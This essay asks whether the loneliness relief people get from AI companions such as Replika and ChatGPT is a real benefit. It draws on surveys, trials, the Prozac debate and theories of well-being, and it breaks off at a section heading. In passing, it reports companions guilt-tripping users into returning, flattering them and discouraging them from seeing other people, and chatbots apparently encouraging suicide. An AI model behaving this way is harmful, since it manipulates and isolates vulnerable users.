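# Is Relief from AI Companionship a Genuine Benefit or a Hollow Substitute?

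## AI companions, loneliness and the Prozac debate

An AI companion is a conversational AI that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. The best-known products built for this purpose are Replika and Character.AI. Other people turn for company to general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, which are designed mainly for tasks like searching, writing and coding. Many users of both kinds of product say they feel less lonely as a result.

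Whether that relief does them any good is disputed. It may be a genuine benefit, meaning it leaves a person's life better for them than it would otherwise have been. Or the companion may be a hollow substitute, replacing human company without supplying what makes that company good. Much of this dispute repeats a 1990s debate about antidepressants.

### How a companion keeps a relationship going

According to *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026), the software company Luka launched Replika in 2017, reportedly as a "digital monument" to a dead friend of its co-founder Eugenia Kuyda. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) report that the number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025.

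Today's AI companions run on large language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever they receive. The model itself has no fixed character and no record of earlier conversations, so before each reply the app typically gives it a character description, saved notes about the user and the latest messages. The model then generates a reply to fit them.

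The persona is the description of the character. Replika gives each user a single customisable character, shown as an animated figure in a room, with a "diary" of what it supposedly did while the user was away. Nomi's users describe their character in free text, and Paradot's characters come with a job and a home city. People do something similar, to a lesser extent, with general assistants. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, surveyed US adults who use AI for social or personal purposes and found that 28% had told their chatbot how to treat them and 19% had given it a name.

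Memory contributes a good deal to people's attachment to AI companions. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, and collected chat excerpts from most of them. One woman said her companion would suddenly mention some small thing she had told it days before, which made her feel that it had really remembered. Another said she grew more attached as the app recorded more about her and its conversations changed to suit her.

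A chatbot also answers at once, even late at night or just after a quarrel, when people often want support and friends are asleep or busy. All five companion apps that Rauh and colleagues tested nudged users to come back, some with daily rewards and others with notifications or messages expressing worry about the user's absence. Several of Chen and Hiniker's participants noticed that their companion's replies kept ending in a question, so conversations had no natural stopping point.

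Companions also tend to agree with their users. One participant said that if she described a problem with her boyfriend, the companion would tell her that she was right and he was wrong, and that it felt good to have someone on her side. Researchers call excessive agreement sycophancy. In the Elon survey, 35% of people said their chatbot at times agreed with them too much.

A general assistant can become a companion without anyone planning it. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a worker who asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about a colleague. The reply is sympathetic, and next time the worker may go straight to venting without asking for help with an email.

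### How many people use them

The figures differ widely, mostly because the surveys measure different things. The Elon researchers found in May 2026 that 27% of US adult internet users were "AI companion users". They included anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. One of these was entertainment, and 66% of the group had used AI for it. Only 20% of the group, or about 5% of adult internet users, had turned to AI when feeling lonely.

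Pew Research Center found something similar with a narrower question. In its February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, 4% said they used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Pew also reports that about one in five adults under 30 got emotional support from chatbots (*1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

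*Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports that 20.2% of a British survey sample had tried a companion platform such as Replika or Character.AI. Of those users, nearly a third had tried one only once or twice, and about 44% used one at least weekly. These regular users were roughly 9% of the whole sample.

Use of AI companions is more common among the young. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

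Dedicated apps seem to account for the smaller part of AI companionship. In *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), which surveyed 467 adults in the US and UK who use text-based AI socially, 74.9% named a general assistant as their companion and 19.7% named a companion app. They spent an average of about five and a half hours a week with it, though this varied very widely. Companionship is still a small share of the use of general assistants. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has estimated that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are emotional, a figure that includes advice and support, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026).

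### Loneliness and how researchers measure it

Loneliness is the painful feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants or needs, so two people with identical social lives can differ in how lonely they are. A widower who sees his children every week may still be desperately lonely. Social isolation means having few contacts with other people, whether or not it hurts, and an outsider could in principle measure it by counting those contacts. A contented hermit is isolated but not lonely. Solitude is time alone that a person has chosen or at least does not mind.

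An AI companion could therefore reduce someone's loneliness without changing how isolated they are. "Relief" here means only a drop in the feeling of loneliness, whether the drop lasts minutes or months and whatever caused it.

Since loneliness is a feeling, researchers have to ask about it, and they do so in several ways:

- The UCLA Loneliness Scale, which psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles first published in 1978, has 20 questions about how often a person feels, for instance, left out or without anyone to turn to. Each answer scores from 1 to 4, for a total between 20 and 80. Large surveys often use a three-question version, about lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated.
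- A single direct question asks how often the person feels lonely. It is quick, but some people are reluctant to apply the word to themselves. The current UCLA questions avoid it for that reason.
- Momentary ratings ask how lonely the person feels right now, perhaps on a scale from 0 to 100, either before and after a conversation or several times a day by phone.

The choice of measure can change the result. Someone might talk to a companion every evening and feel better for an hour, but have the same limited social life as before. Momentary ratings around the conversation will show clear relief, while the UCLA scale may show none. The Gallup survey found a similar gap with social media. Young people who coped with loneliness by scrolling found it about as helpful as others found spending time with someone in person, but those with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often.

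AI companions also make UCLA loneliness scores harder to interpret, in a way no one could have foreseen when the scale was written. If a user starts to count the chatbot as someone to turn to, the score will fall even though nothing has changed between the user and other people. Deciding whether that fall is a real improvement or a flaw in the measurement would nearly settle whether the relief is genuine. Answers also depend on how a survey is conducted. In surveys of general well-being, young people have reported lower well-being than older people online, but higher well-being by telephone.

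### What different studies can show

Young people in Gallup's survey who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not. Lonely people may seek out AI, AI may make people lonelier, or something else, such as a bad year at school, may lead to both loneliness and AI use. Gallup's researchers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish between these explanations because they surveyed each person only once.

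A longitudinal study measures the same people repeatedly over months or years. It can show what came first, such as whether people who took up a companion in the spring were already lonelier the winter before. It can also track slow changes in ordinary life, as people use whichever products they like for as long as they like. But other causes are hard to rule out. Someone who has just moved to a new city may download a companion and become lonelier in the same month, and the move may explain both.

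In a randomized trial, researchers assign participants to groups by chance. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so a clear difference at the end is probably the effect of what the groups did. Randomization also avoids a problem with simple before-and-after comparisons. People seek comfort when they feel worst, and most bad moments pass by themselves, so without a comparison group, this recovery is mistaken for an effect of the companion.

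Shi and colleagues describe a 28-day trial, run in collaboration with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. Some had to discuss personal matters, some had to discuss impersonal ones, and the rest could talk about anything. At the start and the end, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. In the group assigned personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%, while preferences in the group assigned impersonal topics hardly changed. This is good evidence that the topic of conversation affected people's stated preferences, but much weaker evidence about whom they went on to confide in. Because everyone talked to ChatGPT, the trial cannot show how a month with a chatbot compares with a month without one.

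Trials also tend to be short, and people who use a chatbot because a researcher told them to may differ from people who sought one out. The two designs are therefore complementary, and when their results differ, they may have measured different kinds of use or covered different periods.

Studies that use different questionnaires are hard to compare directly, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. If scores on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which runs from 20 to 80, had an SD of 10, an effect of 0.2 SD would be two points.

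### Prozac and the three worries

In 1993 the American psychiatrist Peter Kramer published *Listening to Prozac*, a bestseller about patients taking the antidepressant fluoxetine (Prozac). Some seemed not only to recover but to become more outgoing or more confident than they had ever been. Kramer wrote of "cosmetic psychopharmacology". In *Cosmetic Psychopharmacology and the Goals of Medicine*, Rangel (2007) defines this as the use of psychoactive drugs to change how people function when they have no clinical diagnosis.

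Rangel discusses the case of Linda, who has been shy and despondent since childhood, whatever her circumstances. She has no diagnosis, but she asks for an antidepressant because her gloom gets in the way of her meditation. If the drug works and does her no harm, it is not obvious what the objection could be, and Rangel points out that standard accounts of the goals of medicine include the relief of suffering. Rangel also cites research suggesting that such drugs don't do much for people whose mood is already normal. Loneliness is similar to Linda's gloom in that it is painful and common but not itself a psychiatric diagnosis.

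Philosophers and bioethicists took up Kramer's question. Perring, reviewing the essay collection *Prozac As a Way of Life*, notes that many of its twelve articles start from Kramer's book. Three worries from that debate also apply to AI companions.

One question in the Prozac debate is about authenticity, meaning whether a person's feelings, traits and choices are their own. If a pill makes a melancholy woman cheerful, is she still herself? Elliott (2002), in *Happiness and Sadness*, a talk to the US President's Council on Bioethics, was struck by how many patients said they felt like themselves on the drug.

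Another worry is that the drug treats a symptom and not its cause. A man who is miserable because his job is humiliating may feel better on an antidepressant and stay in the job. The worry is stronger for loneliness if, as some psychologists think, loneliness, like hunger, exists to make people do something about it.

The last is self-alienation, which means being cut off from one's own feelings, desires or situation, so that they no longer seem one's own or no longer guide one's life. In Elliott's version, some situations call for unease, and a person who stops feeling it may have lost something.

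### Where a companion differs from a pill

A pill acts on the brain chemically. It doesn't represent or claim anything, and it can work on someone who has no idea what is in it. An AI companion works through conversation and presents itself as someone. The comfort comes largely from what the words mean to the user, for instance that somebody missed her or understands about her family.

In the Prozac debate, the worry about authenticity concerned only the self. With an AI companion, it also concerns the relationship, and whether the care a person seems to receive is real. This question remains even when users know they are talking to an AI. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that he knew his companion was virtual but still felt she existed, and that he was deeply moved when she said she wished she could cook for him.

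Talking to an AI companion also uses time that could, at least in principle, be spent with other people. A user might talk to one for five hours a week, whereas swallowing an antidepressant takes a few seconds.

A companion can, however, address causes of loneliness in ways no drug can, such as by helping someone word an apology to a sister or rehearse an awkward invitation. In the Elon survey, 53% of companion users agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, but 6% said their chatbot at times discouraged them from talking to others.

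## When relief counts as a benefit

Relief is a genuine benefit only if the person's life goes better for them than it would have otherwise. Both "for them" and "otherwise" need careful interpretation.

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a life goes for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from moral value. Giving money to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive it, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question. Similarly, if a woman spends her evenings with a chatbot and her friends miss her, that is bad for her friends, but whether it is also bad for her is a separate question.

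A change in someone's loneliness score can mislead in either direction because it doesn't show what the score would have been without the companion. If a man's UCLA score falls from 50 to 45 during his first months with a companion, but would have fallen to 40 anyway as he settled into a new town, the companion has set him back. A woman whose score stays at 50 through a divorce may have gained a lot if it would have risen to 60 without the companion.

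Nobody can observe what would have happened without an AI companion, so users have to guess. The philosopher Dan Weijers, interviewed for RNZ's *AI chatbot relationships have 'risks and benefits', experts say* (2025), cited a study of about a thousand US college students in which 3% said that an AI companion had stopped them from harming themselves. If they are right, the benefit is very large. Weijers also mentioned at least two people who died by suicide after conversations in which an AI seemed to encourage them, though he added that in such cases the user often raises the idea first. Any claim that the AI caused these deaths also depends on what would have happened without it.

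Whether relief counts as a benefit also depends on what it is compared with. The health psychologist Elizabeth Broadbent told RNZ that Paro, a robotic seal, reduced loneliness among rest-home residents compared with activities like bingo and bus trips. That is more impressive than an improvement over no activity, but it does not show how the seal compares with a weekly visit from a daughter.

### Three claims inside "hollow"

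People who call AI companionship hollow usually have more than one complaint. *Machines of Comfort*, a master's thesis that rejects AI companions as a solution to loneliness, argues that they offer momentary comfort, that they lack the mutual emotional investment of real companionship, and that in the long run they may make isolation worse. Any of these claims can be true without the others:

- The relief does not last. A nurse who chats with a companion at 3 a.m., when everyone she knows is asleep, may feel better for an hour and no longer. She has no illusions about what it is, and she isn't neglecting anyone.
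- The relief rests on something unreal. A housebound man with no family may feel less lonely for years because his companion seems to love him. His relief lasts and he has given up no human company for it, but perhaps nobody loves him.
- The companion crowds out something better. A woman may use a chatbot as a sort of talking notebook, without believing that it cares, and feel better for months. But she used to spend those evenings with her sister.

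Short-lived relief from an AI companion can still be worth having, just as aspirin is worth taking even though it wears off in a few hours. Brevity makes the benefit smaller, but it is a stronger objection only if something worse follows or if the person mistakes an hour's comfort for a solution. Researchers can measure how long relief lasts and whether people see their friends less, but they also need a theory of well-being to judge whether relief is worse for someone because the companionship isn't real, or how much an evening with a sister is worth.

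### What the theories count

A theory of well-being is about what is good for a person in itself. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains that wealth is good only as a means to something else, while well-being is what ultimately makes a life go well. Since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), philosophers have usually sorted these theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories.

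Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, the value of an experience depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts. Loneliness is painful, so an hour without it is a benefit, whether the relief comes from a friend or a chatbot. Friends matter a great deal to a hedonist, but as wealth does, as a means to more pleasure or less pain. A hedonist can therefore object to an AI companion that leaves someone lonelier next year, but not to one that makes them happier for life by pretending to care.

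Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Someone who wants to write a great novel and wrongly believes they have done so has not got what they wanted. This makes a fall in loneliness harder to interpret, because loneliness is a gap between the relationships a person has and those they want. The gap may close because the person has found a friend, mistakenly thinks they have found one, or no longer wants one as much. All three could feel the same and produce the same UCLA score, but only finding a friend fulfils the original desire. Someone who only wanted to stop feeling lonely, however, has got what they wanted in each case.

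What people want can also change with use. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran randomized trials with 3,532 people, adjusting the model internally to control how relationship-seeking its behaviour was. Over four weeks, people found it less appealing as a source of pleasure, but they showed more signs of attachment and became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A hedonist would conclude that the companion was benefiting people less over time. But if well-being consisted only in fulfilling as many strong desires as possible, satisfying this growing desire would count as a benefit.

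Parfit used an imaginary drug to show what is wrong with that simple view. The drug is free and always available. It gives no pleasure, but anyone who takes it wakes each morning with a powerful desire for more. An addict would fulfill a strong desire every day, yet there seems to be no reason to start taking it. Many desire theorists therefore give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to become an addict. On this view, a user who keeps opening the app but wishes they were not someone who needs it may be getting little of what matters to them.

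Another refinement concerns people who don't know what they are missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan brought up in a monastery who is offered work outside as a cook or gardener, but chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea what the other lives would be like. A teenager who has never had a close friend, and says that a chatbot is all the company he wants, may be in a similar position. Informed-desire theorists ask what he would want if he knew the facts about both kinds of company. But even on their view, having a friend could fulfil his desire only once he had come to want one.

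Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius, quoted in Sventek's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, says that the best kind of friendship is good for its own sake. If so, a person who is content with an AI companion but has no friends lacks something. Critics find this elitist because it implies that outsiders may know better than the person what their life needs. Some philosophers reply with a hybrid theory, in which the benefit of friendship is more than the pleasure it brings, but people benefit only if they enjoy or want the friendship. Objective-list theorists can still oppose any interference with how people spend their evenings, because knowing what is good for someone does not give others the right to impose it.

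All three theories normally count the end of suffering as good. Hedonists do so directly, desire theorists because almost everyone wants to stop suffering, and objective-list theorists because most of their lists include pleasure or freedom from pain. But a widow may want to go on missing her husband, and some lists contain only achievements and virtues. Theorists usually disagree about whether someone who is no longer lonely still lacks anything. Hedonists think nothing is missing if the person feels as good as they would have among friends.

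### The experience machine

The best-known argument that something would still be missing comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. He introduced it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and revised it in *The Examined Life* (1989). Imagine a machine that can give you any experience you like, including that of loving someone and being loved in return. Once connected, you will not remember connecting, so you will think it is all real. Everyone else can connect too, so nobody needs you to stay behind. Would you do it for the rest of your life? The argument runs as follows:

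1. If hedonism is true, nothing matters to how good your life is for you except how it feels from the inside.
2. Life on the machine would feel better from the inside than your real life.
3. So if hedonism is true, life on the machine would be better for you.
4. Most people, thinking only of their own good, would refuse to connect.
5. The best explanation for their refusal is that contact with reality is itself good for people.
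6. So hedonism is probably false.

The argument depends mostly on its fifth step. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, popular preference alone could not prove the point, since most people also value wealth, yet those who don't are not making a mistake. People's refusal to enter the machine is evidence about well-being only if no other explanation fits it better.

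People may have other reasons for declining Nozick's 1974 offer of life in an experience machine. In one of Weijers's experiments, 84% of participants declined, but about a third of those who declined ignored the rules of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Others cited responsibilities to other people, which are a moral reason to decline and not a reason based on their own good.

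People also tend to prefer their current situation, which is known as status quo bias. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested for it by reversing the story. He asked people to imagine learning that their life so far had been a computer program, and that they could now leave. Vlad (2024) reports in *Re-examining Nozick's Experience Machine in View of Emerging AI Companions* that 46% wanted to stay connected when given no details about their real life outside. The figure rose to 59% when they were told that life outside was nothing like the one they knew, and to 87% when told they would wake up in a maximum-security prison. Half wanted to stay even when told they would be multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

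If contact with reality mattered to people as much as the original refusals suggest, far more of them should have left. But status quo bias may not fully explain why people stayed. Leaving the program means losing everyone you know, and reluctance to do that is not obviously irrational. It may even be a sign that people can stay attached to someone after learning that they are simulated, which is roughly the situation of someone who loves an AI companion and knows what it is.

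In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking participants to choose for a stranger who had already spent half her life on a machine. A small majority, 55%, chose the pleasant machine life for her. This result undermines an argument against hedonism that many philosophers had treated as decisive, though it doesn't show that hedonism is true. Hedonists can also explain why reality seems to matter. People get more pleasure from friendship when they value their friends for their own sake, so a habit of valuing real friends would be useful even if pleasure were the only ultimate good.

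Nozick's story also differs from the life of most companion users. He wrote in 1989 that the question was "not whether to try the machine temporarily" but whether to enter it for good. The users surveyed in *Self-Expansion Through AI* spent an average of five and a half hours a week with a companion, or about 5% of their waking time. The rest of their lives went on as before, with real jobs and quarrels. They also know, at least when they stop to think, that they are talking to software, whereas the person in Nozick's machine is wrong about nearly everything.

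Vlad redesigns Nozick's experience machine to resemble Replika. Sessions are short, and users remember their real lives and can leave whenever they like. She thinks many more people would accept this version, which would make it more dangerous. People might try it for amusement, then use it to unwind, then begin to find their families dull by comparison, while telling themselves they could stop. Nozick objects to the machine even if it works perfectly for life, whereas Vlad's objection is mainly that hers would gradually draw people away from others. Whether it would do so is a question about displacement, and answering it requires evidence as well as a thought experiment.

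Nozick's argument applies best to companions on the question of being loved. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined a businessman who is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, and a second man whose life feels the same but whose family and colleagues are pretending for personal gain. Most people think the second life is worse. A user who believes that a companion loves them is in a similar position to the second man if it does not. A user without that belief is not deceived, though they may still lack what the first man has. But the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgments influence people's answers to such comparisons. Also, because both lives feel equally good, even a slight doubt about hedonism gives someone a reason to choose the real one, so their choice reveals little about how much they value reality.

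How people react also depends on what the technology replaces. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that gives pleasure without altering what people perceive, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. An AI companion falls between the two because it leaves a user's view of the world largely intact but adds an apparent friend. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to the virtual world Second Life, where people find meaning in simulated settings. But other people usually control the figures a visitor meets there, so the visitor can form real friendships, which may not be possible with an AI companion.

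Even if Nozick is right that feelings aren't all that matters, his argument gives no reason to think they don't matter. He also asked readers to suppose that they were choosing from an ordinary life, not one of great suffering. For someone in chronic pain or depression, it may be reasonable to connect to the experience machine. Very lonely people are closer to that case than to the comfortable reader Nozick had in mind.

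### Weijers and Munn on companions and well-being

Weijers has since turned from the experience machine to companions. In *AI companions*, Weijers and Munn (2026) start from the importance of friendship for well-being, and use philosophical and empirical work to assess how companions are likely to affect people's lives. They think a billion people may soon consider an AI their friend. If so, even a small average effect on each person would add up to a great deal of good or harm.

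Their earlier work is relevant to whether AI companionship must lack something. In *Can we be friends with AI?* (2023), Munn and Weijers argue that there is no good objection in principle to human–AI friendship, although there may be practical reasons to worry if such friendships become widespread. In *Human–AI friendship is possible and can be good* (2025), they conclude that it is already possible and potentially valuable. In a 2025 conference talk, *Captive friends*, Weijers presents what he calls their "low-bar" definition of friendship, which requires mostly rewarding interactions and mutual positive intentions. He also asks whether it matters that most AI companions, unlike human friends, cannot end the relationship.

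Many users would say that their companion easily meets the condition about rewarding interactions. The condition about mutual intentions is more contested, since critics deny that a language model has any intentions towards its user in the relevant sense. If Munn and Weijers are right, an objective-list theorist can say that a companion provides some friendship as well as relief. That would not make it as good as a close human friendship, because a low bar sets only the minimum for counting as a friend, while Tiberius was describing the best kind.

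### Three invented users

An invented example may make the differences clearer. Maya, Ruth and Ines each score 50 on the UCLA scale, where higher means lonelier, and each sees friends for six hours a week. After three months with an AI companion, Maya and Ruth have dropped to 42 and Ines to 49. Maya and Ines still see their friends for six hours a week, but Ruth now sees hers for only three.

Suppose that without the companion, each woman would have stayed at 50 by doing nothing, dropped to 45 by keeping a diary, or dropped to 41 by talking regularly with a human stranger. In all three cases, she would have kept her six hours with friends.

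| Invented user | Score with companion | Weekly hours with friends | Compared with nothing (50) | Compared with a diary (45) | Compared with a stranger (41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 42 | 6 | 8 points less lonely | 3 points less lonely | 1 point lonelier |
| Ruth | 42 | 3, down from 6 | 8 points less lonely | 3 points less lonely | 1 point lonelier |
| Ines | 49 | 6 | 1 point less lonely | 4 points lonelier | 8 points lonelier |

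Maya is better off on all three theories than if she had done nothing. She suffers less, she presumably wanted to, and she has kept her friendships. Ines has gained very little but lost nothing.

The theories disagree about Ruth. Suppose she enjoys her evenings with the companion as much as she used to enjoy those with her friends, and will continue to. A hedonist would say that she has done exactly as well as Maya. A desire theorist's answer would depend on what Ruth wants. If she cares more about staying close to her friends than about feeling less lonely, she may be worse off overall. If she has lost interest in them, losing them is no loss on a theory based on her present desires, but on one based on informed desires, it depends on whether she would have lost interest had she foreseen the result. An objective-list theorist would count her relief as a gain and the lost friendship as a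 loss, and might well conclude that Ines, who is still lonely, has done better.

Compared with keeping a diary, the companion still leaves Maya better off but looks like a mistake for Ines. The diary is a useful comparison because it also gets people to put their feelings into words. If a companion does no better, its replies may be adding little. Ruth's case remains disputed, but her relief is now only three points, weighed against three hours a week with friends.

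Talking with a stranger would have been slightly better for Maya even on hedonism. An objective-list theorist may think it better by more than one point, since a stranger can take a real interest in her and might become a friend. Ruth would have been less lonely with the stranger and would have kept her friends, so on the assumptions above, every theory now implies that her companion was worse for her than the stranger would have been.

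At least one real trial has used both a diary and a human stranger as comparisons, but neither is automatically the right comparison for a particular person. If Maya would have been too shy to talk to a stranger, the companion still benefited her, because without it she would have stayed at 50. The stranger's better result matters more to a charity choosing between funding chatbots and funding volunteers to phone people like her.

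## Whether companions relieve loneliness, and for how long

Several experiments with different chatbots have found that talking to an AI companion makes people feel less lonely for a while. It is much less clear that any relief remains a few weeks later, and most trials that looked for a lasting effect did not find one.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

The best evidence for short-term relief comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), a working paper that the *Journal of Consumer Research* published in revised form in 2026. The researchers first looked at app-store reviews and found that loneliness came up in 19.5% of reviews of Replika but only 0.4% of reviews of ChatGPT. Reviewers who mentioned loneliness gave Replika an average of 4.73 stars, against 3.96 from everyone else. The higher ratings could mean that Replika helps lonely people,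 or only that lonely people give higher ratings.

The researchers therefore ran an experiment in April 2023. They recruited 601 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and had them spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Some chatted with an AI companion called Jessie, which ran on a version of GPT-3. Others chatted with Jessie, but the researchers told them it was a person. The rest chatted with another participant, watched YouTube or sat alone doing nothing. Everyone completed the three-question UCLA scale before and after, based on how they felt at that moment, with scores from 0 to 100.

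| How people spent 15 minutes | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they believed was human | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Chatting with a person | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The AI did about as well as a human partner, but that partner was an anonymous stranger from the same website, so the result is weak evidence of how a companion compares with a friend. The groups were also small (54 people talked to the AI and 46 to a person), so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

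How much the AI helped depends on the comparison. It looks nearly 12 points better than sitting alone, which made people lonelier, but less than 4 points better than YouTube. The drop in loneliness in the YouTube group narrowly missed statistical significance, the usual test of whether a result is too large to attribute to chance.

People who believed that Jessie was human had the largest drop in loneliness, but they also started out the loneliest. Only 37% of the people the researchers tried to deceive believed it, and the researchers excluded the rest, so the remaining 32 were no longer a random sample. The researchers also excluded about half of all participants for failing a check question, but the results were similar with those participants included.

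### Feeling heard

Some of this relief could come from typing about one's day, or from having something to do. To test this, De Freitas and colleagues gave each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots in May 2024. All three ran on GPT-4 and differed mainly in their instructions. The researchers told the first, Jessie, to be caring and friendly. The second was a general assistant that would help with anything but offered no emotional response. The third would only convert units, do basic arithmetic and correct grammar.

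Loneliness fell by 8.7 points among people who talked to Jessie and by 2.1 points among those who talked to the assistant, and it hardly changed in the third group. Jessie and the assistant used the same underlying model, so Jessie's caring manner must have caused most of the difference.

Participants also rated how heard the chatbot made them feel, using statements like "The chatbot put itself in my shoes". Jessie averaged 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. The researchers used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. They found that feeling heard explained at least twice as much of Jessie's advantage as ratings of the chatbot's performance, such as how well it kept track of the conversation.

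This second step is weaker than the first because the researchers could randomize which chatbot people got but not whether they felt heard. Someone who cheers up for another reason may rate the conversation more highly. The psychologist Nicholas Epley also doubts that chatbots supply what matters most. He told Fortune (2026) that talking to one "doesn't get that sense of being known by another person". His view may be compatible with the study's finding, because people can feel that someone has listened closely without feeling that the listener knows them.

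Asking people how lonely they are before a conversation might affect the result by putting loneliness on their minds, so in a last experiment, with 713 people, the researchers asked only afterwards. People who had talked to Jessie averaged 25.6 for loneliness, against 36.9 for those who had talked to the limited chatbot, a gap of 0.40 SD. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), adds that distraction and talking about oneself are not enough to explain the effect.

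### A week of conversations

These 15-minute sessions could not show whether the relief lasted more than a few hours. De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long trial. One group talked for 15 minutes a day to Jessie, which now had a memory of earlier conversations. A control group only answered the loneliness questions once a day, which took about a minute and a half. All seven days were completed by 314 people in the first group and 362 in the control group.

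On average, loneliness fell from 36.6 before a conversation to 30.7 after it, and the drop was significant every day. But most of the relief had gone by the next day. Loneliness declined by only about a point a day over the week, although each conversation lowered it by nearly six points on average. It declined at least as fast in the control group, who had not talked to a chatbot. The researchers suggest that people may have found the daily check-ins supportive in themselves.

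So each conversation brought relief that lasted more than a few minutes but probably less than a day. We can't be more exact, because nobody asked the participants again later in the evening. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%). This could make the chatbot look more effective than it was if the people who disliked it left, but the results were similar when the dropouts were included.

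The authors became more cautious in describing their findings. In 2024 they wrote that an AI companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week", but in the journal version they refer to "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". Hermann, a marketing professor quoted by Schoenberger, calls the paper the first rigorous causal evidence of "momentary relief". The authors say the effect of much longer use remains an open question.

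Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, an account of a seminar on this research, reports that the loneliest people benefited most. If true, that matters because they need relief most. But people who score very high for loneliness once tend to score lower the next time, whatever happens in between, so the loneliest would probably show a larger drop even if the chatbot helped everyone equally.

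### A chatbot, a fellow student and a diary

Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, tested whether the effects of daily conversations build up over two weeks. The study was a thesis at the University of British Columbia, and a journal article with four co-authors followed in 2026. Li recruited 296 first-semester university students, many of whom had just left their friends and family, and randomly assigned them to one of three daily tasks. Some texted a chatbot called Sam, some texted another first-year student chosen at random, and some wrote a single sentence about their day.

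The researchers tried to make Sam as good a friend as possible. In *Who Reduces Loneliness Better*, Li told Hepburn that they drew on decades of research into what makes a friend supportive. Sam asked follow-up questions, responded warmly to good news and remembered what a student had mentioned days before. It ran on GPT-4o mini, inside an app that many students already used. Students in both texting groups had to send at least one message a day, but sent about eight to ten.

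Everyone completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the study and again on day 15. Only the students who texted another student had become less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports a drop of about 9% for them, compared with about 2% for the chatbot and diary groups. For a student who started at 40 on the scale, that would be a drop of about three and a half points with a fellow student and less than one with Sam.

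UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the diary. But their positive mood and sense of isolation did not improve, whereas both improved among students who texted each other. Li compares the chatbot to a "digital painkiller" that eases acute distress without reducing loneliness in the longer run.

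To check whether the chatbot, Sam, was supportive enough, the researchers had a GPT model rate about 2,000 daily conversations. Sam showed considerably more empathy than the human partners did, but the students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li thinks giving support may be what was missing, since people may need to give it as well as receive it to feel that they matter.

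A simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend. A third of the human pairs exchanged contact details. The chat rooms stayed open for a week after the study, and 33% of students in human pairs kept using theirs, compared with 14% of those with Sam and 3% of those with a diary. This may also be why a human partner did better than the chatbot here but only matched it in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, where participants would never meet the stranger again.

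The result has limits. Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the human pairs met briefly in person before texting, which may have given them a head start. Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, and a campus is full of potential friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, told UBC News that companions might still be valuable to more isolated people, such as the elderly. Because Sam did no worse than the diary, the trial also provides no evidence that chatbots make people lonelier.

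### Replika against word games

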